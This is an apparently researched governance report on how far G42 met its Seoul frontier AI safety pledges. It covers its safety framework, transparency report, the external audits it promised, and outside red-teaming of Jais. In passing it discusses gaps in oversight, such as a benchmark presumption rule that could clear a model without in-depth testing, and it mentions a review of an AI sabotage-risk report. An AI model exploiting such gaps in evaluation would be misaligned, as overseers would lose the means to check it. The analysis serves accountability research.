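# G42's Seoul pledges on transparency and outside evaluation: what it published and whom it let in

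## What did G42 promise at Seoul about openness to outsiders?

G42 is a technology holding group based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It runs data centres and cloud services, supplies AI systems to governments and companies, and trains language models, including Jais for Arabic and English and Nanda for Hindi, both from its unit Inception. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and state officials have served with him on the board. When the American private equity firm Silver Lake invested in G42, it named two of these officials, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and the head of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund. Silver Lake holds a minority stake, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. Microsoft also holds a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, was among the directors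 at the 2025 year-end meeting described in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in OpenAI and Anthropic. Two other G42 directors, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, attended the MGX board meeting covered in WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

In May 2024 G42 and fifteen other organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) online on 21 May and added further signatories in February 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, has a preamble and eight paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V cover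 assessing and controlling severe risks, paragraph VI covers internal accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover what outsiders get to see and do.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. The text sets no penalty and names no body to decide whether a company has kept them. At the time, a reporter asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

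Each signatory did accept one deadline, agreeing to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Signatories could change their approach afterwards if they told the public and gave reasons.

### Paragraph VII: public reporting, and more for trusted actors

Under paragraph VII, signatories "will" provide public transparency on the implementation of paragraphs I to VI. A safety framework is a plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it intends to do if it finds them. A report on implementation would also have to cover what the company then did, such as which models it assessed, how close they came to its thresholds, which safeguards it applied and who signed off.

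Paragraph VII seems to commit signatories to reporting what they actually did, not only to publishing a framework. A signatory could argue that the framework is enough, because the preamble treats it as the means by which companies "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, but then paragraph VII would add nothing to the preamble. The paragraph sets no schedule or minimum content, so a short annual report on what the company did could satisfy it as well as a long technical paper for every model.

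As an exception, a company may withhold material if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. For example, detailed results from a biological weapons test could help somebody build a weapon. The exception applies only "insofar as" disclosure would do harm, so one sensitive result does not excuse silence about everything else. But the company does the weighing itself and has no explicit duty to announce that it withheld anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test's results were kept secret or the test was never run.

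Under paragraph VII, signatories "should" still share the more detailed information they don't make public with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". The words "should" and "as appropriate" make this weaker than the duty to inform the public. The text doesn't define "trusted actors" beyond that example, but it defines a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters, which for G42 is the UAE.

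The fallback of sharing information privately with trusted actors is an odd fit for G42, whose chairman is the deputy ruler of the emirate where the company has its headquarters. Sending a confidential evaluation to a UAE government body would plainly satisfy the wording, and a technically competent agency might well find problems that G42 had missed. But this would be weaker evidence of independent scrutiny than the same disclosure by a company whose leaders had no role in their home government. Microsoft could also count as a trusted actor, but it is a shareholder with a seat on G42's board. Neither relationship puts G42 in breach of anything, but both affect how much weight a reader should give to a statement that G42 shared information privately.

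### Paragraph VIII: explaining who takes part, "if at all"

Paragraph VIII obliges signatories to disclose how outsiders take part, "if at all", in judging their safety work. Outsiders here can be academics, members of the public, civil society groups or governments. Because of the words "if at all", signatories must disclose outside involvement but need not have any. A company could keep this promise in full by stating that no outsider had tested its models, reviewed its framework or checked whether it follows that framework, but it would break the promise if it hired outside testers and never mentioned them.

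G42 promised to explain who outside the company, if anyone, is involved in testing, without committing to allow outside testing. The promise is modest but useful, because even if G42 honestly answers that nobody is involved, customers and regulators learn something they could not otherwise be sure of.

The explanation has to cover the assessment of the models' risks, the adequacy of the safety framework, and the company's adherence to that framework. Companies and commentators often use words like "independent review" or "audit" for all three, though each requires different work and access.

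- **Risks of the models.** Outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities, or try to break its safeguards. They need access to the model, preferably before release and in a version that does not refuse their questions. They need not read the framework at all.
- **Adequacy of the framework.** Outsiders judge whether the plan would keep risks acceptably low if the company followed it. Anyone can do a fair amount of this from the published document, without the company's help.
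- **Adherence to the framework.** Outsiders check whether the company did what it wrote down. For this they need internal records: which tests staff ran and when, what they reported, and what management decided.

Other signatories' policies show that outside involvement can cover one of the three subjects in paragraph VIII without covering the other two. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the relevant passages in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the version METR quotes, Anthropic undertook to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures. The review would cover only adherence, since Anthropic added that it would not look at substantive outcomes. xAI cited independent assessments of its models on realistic hacking tasks, which bear on model risk but don't show whether xAI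 follows its own policy. Any claim of outside involvement in G42's case must therefore be matched to the subject it covers before it can count as an answer to paragraph VIII.

### Where the commitments do call for outside testing

The pledge to let outsiders test models lies elsewhere in the text, in two places of unequal strength.

Under paragraph I, risk assessments "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators or home governments. This is a duty to take results into account, but it does not clearly oblige a company to obtain them, and "as appropriate" leaves room to decide that a given model does not warrant the expense.

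The preamble is a better basis than paragraph VIII for arguing that G42 promised external model evaluation, meaning tests by an organisation independent of the developer. In it, the signatories affirm their commitment to a list of current best practices. The first is "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models and systems for severe and novel threats, which appears without the qualifier "as appropriate". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails or how somebody could misuse it. The list also includes encouraging third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, and publicly reporting models' capabilities and limitations.

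However, the reporting duty in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI, not the preamble. A company that arranged external red-teaming would have to mention it under paragraph VIII, which covers who takes part, but no clause expressly requires the company to publish what the red team found. The closest is the preamble's promise to report capabilities and limitations, which a company could keep by reporting its own figures.

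Under paragraph II, companies should also seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, when defining the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. This gives outsiders a real role while a company is drafting its framework, but it is different from having them assess the finished document.

### The Framework G42 published

G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, and credited METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, with supporting its development. The framework centres on the Frontier Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a model needs substantially stronger safeguards. The initial list, as quoted by METR, covers two areas: biological threats, such as helping a person with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, and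 offensive cybersecurity, meaning automating attacks that could cause critical damage. (The press release adds autonomous decision-making as a third area, but G42's website mentions autonomous operation only as a possible later addition.) Safeguards rise through four deployment levels, which protect against misuse of a released product, and four security levels, which protect against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Level 1 involves no new measures, while level 4 should withstand attackers backed by a state programme. If G42 cannot reach the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict deployment; if it cannot reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework, and its four members at the launch were G42's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible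 AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. G42 also promises public reporting and an annual external review in the document.

All four members of the board held G42 posts, so the governance mechanisms are not independent in the sense that matters for paragraph VIII, although the announcement described them as independent. Andrew Jackson, who led the board, was also chief executive of Inception, the unit that develops G42's own language models. An internal board is a normal way to carry out paragraph VI, on accountability within the company, but its reviews do not count as involving outsiders.

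### Do G42's models fall under the commitments at all?

These duties may not apply to any of G42's models. Every reference to AI models or systems in the Seoul commitments covers only frontier AI, which the end of the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

Read strictly, this is a very high bar. A model less capable than the leading ones is not frontier AI, however widely people use it, and a company with only such models has nothing to assess under paragraph I and little to report under paragraph VII. The evidence suggests that G42 was in this position, at least until late 2025. METR lists it, with Microsoft and the coding start-up Magic, among companies "that have not yet trained and deployed frontier models". The phrase is a heading over a group of policy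 excerpts, not a measured result, but METR had helped G42 with the Framework and presumably knew its situation reasonably well.

The Framework has a rule for models behind the frontier. G42 first runs preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. G42 does an in-depth evaluation only if the preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. This is a sensible way to save effort, since a generally weaker model will usually be less dangerous, but it could fail where the benchmarks miss the relevant skill, for instance in a model tuned for biology. The rule also lets G42 clear a model largely on the basis of outside tests of another developer's model.

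On the reading more generous to the public, a signatory owes the duties for its most capable general-purpose models, whatever their rank. Taken literally, the definition would release any company that fell behind the leaders from most of what it had just signed, and it is hard to believe that sixteen organisations at Seoul agreed to a text that bound only three or four of them at any one time. G42's own language also supports this reading. Its website refers to "its frontier AI models", and its Framework promises evaluations of "our models" throughout their lifecycle and routine reviews of the most capable ones. G42 has remained interested in the frontier since Seoul. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that Xiao called frontier open models "essential" when G42 joined the Nvidia-led alliance, though that remark is not evidence that G42 has built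 one.

Even the strict reading could apply to G42, because the commitments cover signatories that develop and deploy frontier *systems* as well as models, and G42 sells systems built on other companies' models. Its subsidiary Inception42 has signed agreements to bring OpenAI's GPT models to the oil company ADNOC and to support their adoption in government and education, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. OpenAI also signed the Seoul commitments and would naturally assess the underlying model. But under paragraph I, a risk assessment should also consider the context of deployment, which G42 would know more about than OpenAI. The commitments don't make clear whether such a product counts as G42's "own" system.

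The choice of reading matters most for external model evaluation. If G42 has no frontier model, the absence of outside tests does not breach the preamble or paragraph I. The choice matters much less for the rest of paragraph VIII, because the definition narrows only references to models and systems, and a safety framework is neither. G42 published a framework, so it is fair to expect the company to report whether outsiders have judged it adequate and whether anyone outside has checked that the company follows it. Paragraph VII falls in between. Even a company that believes its models fall short of the frontier could report which benchmarks it ran, how the models scored and which outside model it compared them with. Without those figures, nobody else can confirm from the company's reporting that the strict reading exempts it.

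## What has G42 published about carrying out its pledges?

G42 has published two main documents on AI safety since the Seoul summit, the Framework in February 2025 and a Responsible AI Transparency Report in October 2025. Of the two, only the transparency report could show whether G42 has followed the Framework. It describes the company's committees and procedures at length but contains no dangerous-capability result for any G42 model.

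### The reporting promises and the timetable

When it announced the Framework, G42 said it would publish a transparency report "sharing key safety insights and risk assessments". On its website, G42 promised to publish such reports every year and to make the Framework public. Cabral, in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, reported on the day of the launch that G42 would produce both internal and public transparency reports.

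The most demanding part of G42's promise is to share "risk assessments". A company can offer safety insights in general terms, but a risk assessment is a judgement about a particular model or product, so publishing one means naming what was assessed and giving the conclusion. G42 did not say how many assessments it would share, or for which models. Microsoft was more specific in its framework. In a passage that METR quotes, it promised to publish a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification, while taking care over hazardous or commercially sensitive details.

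G42 also set a timetable for putting the Framework into effect. It gave the phases in months rather than calendar dates, so the dates here are counted from publication on 6 February 2025.

| Phase | Planned work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 6 months | Governance structures, basic security protocols, definitions of dangerous capabilities | Due by 6 August 2025 |
| 2: 6–12 months | Wider operational safeguards, red-teaming exercises, monitoring | Due by 6 February 2026 |
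| 3: after 12 months | Continuous improvement, new safety technology, outside collaboration | From 6 February 2026, with no end date |

The transparency report came out about two months after phase 1 fell due and four months before phase 2 did. That was too early to fault it fairly for unfinished red-teaming, but G42 could have used it to confirm that phase 1 was complete. The report did not mention the three phases. It referred to a two-year roadmap for responsible AI as a whole but gave no dates for the steps.

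### What the 2025 transparency report contains

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers responsible AI in general, including privacy, discrimination, staff training and environmental impact, with a small part on severe risks from advanced models. In a case study on the Seoul commitments, G42 refers readers to a later section for details of how it applies the Framework. That section contains a short summary of the Framework, some of it word for word from the February press release. G42 names the areas the thresholds cover, the two kinds of safeguard and the committee in charge, but gives no example of applying any of this to a model.

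The report gives the most detail on who inside G42 is responsible for what. A Responsible AI Executive Council, which takes its authority from the group's chief executive, sets policy and reports to G42's board. A Review Committee assesses the AI products G42 builds or buys and can halt a project in extreme cases. A separate committee approves frontier and sensitive uses. A central team does the daily work, helped by "ambassadors" in the business units who carry out risk assessments and pass on concerns.

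In October 2025 the Executive Council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not started work. If so, G42 was behind on its governance structures two months after they were due. However, the Council is part of the wider responsible AI programme, and the Framework relies on a different body, the Frontier AI Governance Board.

That body seems to have changed. In its 2025 report, G42 assigns the Board's duties to a committee, which it calls by two slightly different names and whose members it does not list. G42 may have merged the Board with a committee on sensitive uses, but it did not explain the change. In December 2025, METR was still quoting the Framework's original description of the Board and its four posts.

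It is also unclear who gives final approval. G42 writes that the central team is responsible for signing off projects, but in its workflow chart the committees review a system, which then needs sign-off before it goes live. Perhaps the team approves a project at the start and the committees approve the system at the end, which would be sensible, but G42 does not say so.

G42 divides its responsible AI policy into 23 initiatives, each with its own execution plan. They include the Framework, red-teaming, monitoring of models in use and external auditing. G42 said many were "already underway" and the rest would start in the near term. It did not mark which were which, so the list does not show whether G42 was already applying the Framework or had only scheduled it.

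The two main risk assessments come at fixed points in a project:

- **Before development**, staff consider the intended use, the people affected, possible bias in the data and privacy. The Review Committee examines the result, and frontier models go up to the specialised committee. If staff cannot bring an excessive risk down, the project stops.
- **Before deployment**, staff test the system in varied scenarios, attack it to find weaknesses and compare its performance across demographic groups. The relevant committee has to be satisfied before launch.

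A further assessment applies to AI that G42 buys, with a checklist of more than forty questions.

These procedures are reasonable, but they are general ethics assessments. G42 bases them on the principles of human autonomy, avoiding harm, and justice, and its description does not mention biological weapons or automated hacking. A model could pass every check described without anyone learning whether it helps a novice develop a weapon. The in-depth evaluation in the Framework would show this, but G42 does not explain how that evaluation relates to the other assessments.

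The most useful item in the report for checking G42's conduct may be a new Model Repository. It covers every model G42 is developing, from the design phase on, and includes each model's updates, risk assessments, tests and uses. An outsider would need a record like this to know whether G42 follows its Framework. G42 describes the repository as available to developers and deployers within the group, and gives the public no summary of its contents.

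The report does give some measured results on other subjects. By October 2025, 92% of full-time staff had completed basic training in AI risks, ethical requirements and the European Union's AI Act. QudraTech, a scheme that trains Emiratis in data annotation and red-teaming, had 130 working annotators and had digitised more than 70,000 pages of Arabic text. It had also helped add 14 billion tokens, the small pieces of text from which a language model learns, to the training data for Jais, the only G42 language model the report names. The details about Jais concern its training data.

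### What the report leaves out

G42 has published no capability results in biology or cybersecurity, the two areas in which the Framework sets thresholds. According to METR, when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices, assessed how well it could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open biology benchmark. G42 could have begun with much less, such as one benchmark score for Jais next to the score of a stronger model that evaluators had found to be below the threshold. That would have shown G42 applying its own rule for models behind the frontier.

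G42 does not state whether it has assessed any models against a threshold, or which ones. It also has not assigned any model a deployment or security level, not even level 1, which requires no new measures.

The exception in paragraph VII is a poor explanation for these gaps, since a list marking each model "below" would hardly help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. It seems more likely that G42 thought its models were too weak to need the full evaluation, or that it had not yet done the work. The report doesn't give enough information to tell which. The first would be a finding worth publishing, while the second would mean that an important part of the Framework was not yet in use.

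Much of the report describes future plans. G42 "will conduct" annual external audits, will give its technical teams specialised training, and plans to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It was still putting in place procedures for reporting incidents and new benchmarks for high-risk conditions. G42 describes red-teaming mainly as a requirement that staff use both automated and manual methods, and gives no number of exercises or example of a flaw it found and fixed. It also has an anonymous hotline, managed by an outside contractor, through which employees and partners can raise concerns about AI, but the report does not include the number of concerns received.

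G42 openly calls the report "not a declaration of completion". Publishing plans is reasonable in a first report, eight months after the Framework, but the Framework was already a plan, and paragraph VII is about implementation.

G42 has also not said directly whether it gives fuller information to trusted actors, the other half of paragraph VII. It acknowledges that oversight lies with the UAE's AI ministry and mentions its work with UNESCO and the World Economic Forum, but taking part in such networks does not mean it has shown anyone an evaluation. The Executive Council is also to report to shareholders, including Microsoft, "as required", but those reports would cover the Council's activities and remit, which need not include model tests. G42 may well have shared results privately, and paragraph VII does not require it to say so.

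### The first six paragraphs, one by one

The table compares paragraphs I to VI of the Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces, with what G42 has published for the whole group: the Framework, its announcement and the 2025 transparency report.

| Paragraph | Promised | Process described | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Assessments before development and before deployment; compulsory red-teaming | No assessment of a named model |
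| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close models come | Thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity | The thresholds, but no model's position against them |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Four deployment levels and four security levels | The levels, but none assigned to a named model |
| IV | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold | Restrict deployment or pause development | The procedure, but no statement on whether G42 has had to use it |
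| V | Keep investing in the ability to assess and reduce risk | Two-year roadmap; new benchmarks and safeguards in development | Some public evaluation tools, but no budget or staffing figures |
| VI | Maintain internal accountability, with roles and resources | Executive Council, two committees, central team, ambassadors | 92% of full-time staff trained, but no record of committee decisions |

G42 does best on paragraphs II to IV, which largely require a company to write down its thresholds, safeguards and procedures in advance, as a published framework does. Paragraph II also requires a signatory to assess whether its models have crossed the thresholds. On that requirement and those that follow, G42's publications describe procedures but report no outcomes.

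### The X-Risks Leaderboard

G42 did launch a tool that could have supplied some of the missing results, the X-Risks Leaderboard. It appeared with the Framework in February 2025, and G42 presented it as the way to put the Framework into practice. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on the same tests. This one covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and it runs on a set of safety tests at Inception. Chemistry is an odd addition because the Framework has no chemical threshold, so a worrying score there would not trigger any particular safeguard.

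A public leaderboard that listed Jais and Nanda alongside the leading models would let anyone check the comparison that the Framework calls for when a model is behind the frontier. However, G42 did not name the models in its announcement, and web searches do not turn up the leaderboard's page. It is unconfirmed whether the leaderboard includes G42's own models or whether anyone still updates it.

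The 2025 transparency report does not mention the X-Risks Leaderboard, which G42 had launched eight months earlier. This gives some reason to doubt that the leaderboard is still in use. In a case study on its role in AI evaluation, G42 describes two other leaderboards. MEDIC, from the group's healthcare company M42, grades clinical language models on areas such as medical reasoning and patient safety. AraGen grades Arabic text on six qualities, including correctness and harmlessness. G42 may have dropped the X-Risks Leaderboard, or whoever compiled the report may have overlooked it.

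The leaderboard would be G42's own work even if it were well kept. Inception hosts the safety tests and also develops Jais and Nanda, so any scores for those two models would be self-reported. The case study comes under the heading of "independent AI evaluation", and a G42 tool can be independent when it tests another company's model. Scores for Jais and Nanda would count towards paragraph VII but not as external model evaluation. Someone would also have to interpret them, because a benchmark score alone would not show whether a model had reached the Framework's biological threshold.

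### Model cards and later editions

Threshold results could also appear in model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training, performance and limits. Besides Jais and Nanda, Inception (2025) lists a third bilingual language model, Sherkala. In October 2025 G42 was adding responsible AI information to its existing cards so that they would cover more than technical details, which implies that the older cards had little of it, at least in a consistent form. A card that reported a biology or hacking test and compared the result with the Framework would fill several gaps in the table, and G42 could publish one with each release without waiting for the annual report. Its group-wide documents do not point to any such card. G42 has also issued a Responsible AI Compendium, which it lists separately from the transparency report, and a threshold result there would also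 count.

No revised Framework has turned up, and in May 2026 G42's download page didn't mention a new version. Some other companies had already revised theirs. METR's December 2025 comparison covers the second version of OpenAI's framework and the third of Google DeepMind's. If a model reaches a Frontier Capability Threshold, G42 has committed to revise its Framework by adding a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. The lack of a revision is therefore consistent with no G42 model having reached a threshold, but also with nobody having checked.

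G42 does not appear to have published a 2026 transparency report either. In April 2026, the web page for its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) offered only that edition. G42 intends to update the report annually, so the second edition is due around October 2026 and is not yet clearly late. It would be the first edition published after the end of phase 2, and so the first that could cover a full year of red-teaming and monitoring under the Framework.

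## Has anyone outside G42 tested its models or audited its Framework?

No independent organisation is known to have tested a G42 model for dangerous capabilities or checked whether G42 follows its Framework. There is more evidence on whether the Framework is adequate. METR and SaferAI advised G42 while it was writing the Framework, and SaferAI later assessed the published text.

### Advice on the draft, and a later assessment

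G42 has described this help in slightly different ways. In its February 2025 press release, G42 said insights from METR and SaferAI had helped shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies. On its website, it says it built the Framework "in collaboration with" both organisations. In its 2025 transparency report, it adds that its teams "worked intensively" on the Framework after the Seoul summit. G42 does not say which parts the two organisations advised on, whether it took their advice or whether it paid for it. No matching account from METR or SaferAI has turned up.

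METR's staff could tell G42 that a threshold was vague or a safeguard too weak just by reading the draft. To evaluate Jais, they would have needed access to the model, a set of biology or hacking tasks, and time to draw out its best performance. G42 doesn't claim that they had any of this. But METR is best known for testing models, so a reader who sees its name next to G42's could easily assume that it tested one of the company's models.

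Drafting advice is also weaker evidence than a review of the finished document, because an adviser usually comments in private and the client decides what to keep. A reviewer judges the final text and ideally had no part in writing it.

SaferAI has since come close to giving such a verdict. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, including G42's, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every criterion, they gave the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. This is an outside assessment of the Framework's adequacy, although SaferAI had helped to develop the Framework. They assessed written commitments, which they warn may not reflect what companies do in practice, so the scores are not evidence that G42 follows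 the Framework.

They also quote G42 as saying it will seek outside experts' advice on its assessments only "as deemed appropriate", which leaves the decision to G42.

### The annual external review

G42 made a firmer promise about reviews, but its wording has varied. The Framework's text is as METR quotes it.

| Document | Promise | What the reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| The Framework, February 2025 | An annual external review "to ensure adequacy" | Whether the Framework is good enough |
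| Press release, February 2025 | Internal governance audits, plus annual external reviews "to ensure compliance" | Whether G42 follows it |
| The 2025 transparency report | Annual "external governance audits to ensure compliance" | Whether G42 follows it, perhaps only on governance |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework is good enough, from compliance reviews, which assess whether the company follows it. A company could pass a compliance review by fully following a weak framework, or have an excellent framework that its staff ignore.

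G42 may intend a single exercise to cover both. The Framework passage also mentions benchmarking G42's practices against industry standards, so a reviewer would look at some of the company's conduct as well as the Framework's text. But a company could meet industry standards while breaking its own policy.

The governance audits also changed from internal in February to external by October, and G42 did not explain the difference. The word "audit" also leads readers to expect more than a review, since Homewood and colleagues note that audits tend to be more formal and to give a higher level of assurance. The wording could simply be loose drafting.

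In October 2025 G42 was still saying that it "will conduct" the audits. It told readers that the following pages of the report had further details of the audit process, but those pages describe no external audit. They cover whistleblowing, environmental policy, international standards, record-keeping and the internal workflow. The workflow chart has an item called "Auditing", which consists of documenting governance, risks and responsibilities, with conformity assessments "as needed", but it doesn't mention an outside auditor.

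In the same chart, "independent teams" test frontier and high-risk models. G42 doesn't say these teams come from outside the company, and elsewhere in the report it calls its own Review Committee independent. Later it says efforts are underway to incorporate external audits, which again suggests none had taken place.

Counting from the Framework's publication, the first annual review was due by 6 February 2026. No reviewer's name, review date or finding has turned up. The October report can't be faulted for this because it came out before the deadline, but as of October 2026 the review is eight months late unless G42 held it privately.

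G42 deserves some credit for promising compliance reviews, since Homewood and colleagues name only G42 and Anthropic as companies that had committed to them by May 2025. They suggest a simple "minimalist" version, in which a large accounting firm reads the company's public documents and organisation charts and compares them with the framework as written, and the company publicly acknowledges that the review took place. In a more ambitious version, the reviewer also sees internal procedures and interviews staff every twelve months, and the company publishes the overall result. G42's annual schedule fits the more ambitious version, but the company has not yet published the acknowledgement that the minimalist one requires.

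A serious reviewer at G42 could start with the Model Repository, the internal record of each model's tests and risk assessments. They could pick a recent model, check that its preliminary evaluations were done before launch, and ask the governance committee's members what they saw and decided. Caution is reasonable because reviewers can leak sensitive information, and Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may cost smaller AI companies too much. But G42 is not a small company, and it could name a reviewer without revealing secrets.

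Few companies have had stricter outside scrutiny than G42. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance and says the best current practice reaches only the lowest. It lists METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples at that level. By that standard, G42's lack of a published audit was normal at the end of 2025, but G42 was unusual in having promised one every year.

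### How the presumption rule works

The Framework lets G42 clear a model behind the frontier without outside testing if the model scores below one from outside G42 that evaluators have already cleared. This is a form of relative capability assessment, the term *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) uses for inferring a new model's risk by comparing it with models already evaluated. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

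The scores below are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose there are two open biology benchmarks with 200 questions each.

| Model (invented) | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reference model | 62% | 48% | Evaluators already judged it definitively below the threshold |
| G42 model A | 51% | 37% | Presumed below |
| G42 model B | 61.5% | 47.5% | Presumed below |
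| G42 model C | 55% | 53% | Unclear |

The rule suits Model A best. The model scores well below the reference model on both tests, so G42 avoids an in-depth evaluation, which might involve months of work with biologists and trials with novices.

Model B passes by one question on each benchmark. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.5 percentage points here, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance. G42 requires only "lower performance", while an example framework for developers behind the frontier, published on METR's website, requires scores substantially lower than those of known models, which would exclude model B.

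Model C is weaker on one benchmark and stronger on the other. G42's wording is unclear about whether a model must score lower on every relevant benchmark or only on average. The Frontier Model Forum's illustration is a model that scores "consistently lower", which would exclude model C.

Even a wide gap can mislead, because users may later improve a model through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), better prompts or added tools. The Framework does provide for such techniques, known as elicitation, and says that G42 may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages. But in the text METR quotes, this provision seems to be part of the in-depth evaluations, which a model cleared by the presumption might never undergo. G42 could then clear an Arabic model because it did badly on a biology test in English.

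The reference model's result may also be unreliable. In a passage METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in use. Other companies also test against their own thresholds. Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, while G42's biological threshold concerns someone with only introductory biology. A model that gives little useful help to a science graduate might still help a beginner, or the reverse, so G42 would have to explain why the other company's result applies to its own threshold.

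Benchmarks for language models are also of little use for assessing biological design tools, which are specialised models for work such as designing proteins. G42 acknowledges in the Framework that less research exists on evaluating these tools and says developing measures for them is critical.

The rule requires only that the outside model "has been evaluated", which could mean by its own developer. G42 could therefore clear a model by comparing its own test scores with another company's self-assessment. This would be sensible for a model as weak as model A, but it would involve no external evaluation.

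### Have outsiders tested G42's models?

No evaluation of a G42 model by METR, a government institute or a commercial testing firm has turned up. The best evidence of outside testing is a sentence in the 2025 transparency report, where G42 says that independent assessments and collaborative testing, "including third-party red teaming", play a vital role in finding risks early. This suggests that someone outside the company has red-teamed at least some of its AI systems.

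G42 names no tester, model or date, and gives no result. It then says partnerships "are being established" with cybersecurity and other experts to develop safeguards, so the sentence may partly describe plans. Red-teaming can also mean anything from trying to make a chatbot produce insults to checking whether it can help with a cyberattack. Still, this sentence is the closest G42 comes in the report to answering paragraph VIII's question about who takes part in assessing its models.

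The lack of a named tester doesn't prove that none exists. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside assessments was sparse across the industry at the end of 2025, and that companies sometimes used evaluators without naming them. Most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, now requires large frontier developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. G42 could add similar information to the model card for Jais.

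Researchers can also test a model after release without its developer's help. MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* describes a comparison of harmful answers from five language models, including Jais, which did somewhat worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o and better than Meta's LLaMA3. The results are useful for judging everyday safety in Arabic, but the test didn't measure whether Jais could help someone build a weapon or automate a serious cyberattack.

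The testers were not fully separate from the developer either. They worked for the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which The Express Tribune describes as a collaborator on Jais with G42's Inception and the American chip company Cerebras. The researchers themselves may not have been involved in building the model.

### Microsoft and the joint foundation

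Microsoft has a formal assurance agreement with G42, but it is not an audit of G42's models. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Brad Smith would join G42's board. The companies backed the deal with a binding agreement, now called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which gives assurances to the American and UAE governments. Its subjects include security, export rules, checks on customers and the responsible use of AI.

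Some of the agreement overlaps with the Framework. Strong security could help G42 prevent theft of its model weights, and customer checks could keep a dangerous system from the wrong buyer, but neither shows what a model can do. Responsible use could in principle include testing, but it is unconfirmed whether the agreement requires anyone to test Jais or Nanda, or whether anyone has tested them under it.

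The agreement is also about ten months older than the Framework, so its original terms can't have required anyone to check that G42 follows the Framework, though the companies could have added such a check later. In its 2025 transparency report, G42 mentions Microsoft several times as a partner in research and training but does not mention the agreement.

Microsoft has the expertise to evaluate a language model, but it is a G42 shareholder with a director on the company's board. It would therefore be less independent than Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be. They say auditors should be free from commercial or political influence and should disclose their financial relationships. If Microsoft did test a G42 model, the result would be worth reading, especially if the methods were published, but it would not replace a test by an organisation with no stake in the company.

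The Responsible AI Future Foundation has a similar problem because G42 founded it, together with Microsoft and MBZUAI. According to G42, the Abu Dhabi institute is independent of its founders and works on research, industry practice and the inclusion of the Global South. G42 does not say that the foundation tests its models or reviews its Framework. If the foundation took on that work, readers would need to know who pays for it and who appoints its leaders, since G42 developed Jais, MBZUAI helped build the model and Microsoft owns shares in G42.

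### Government access

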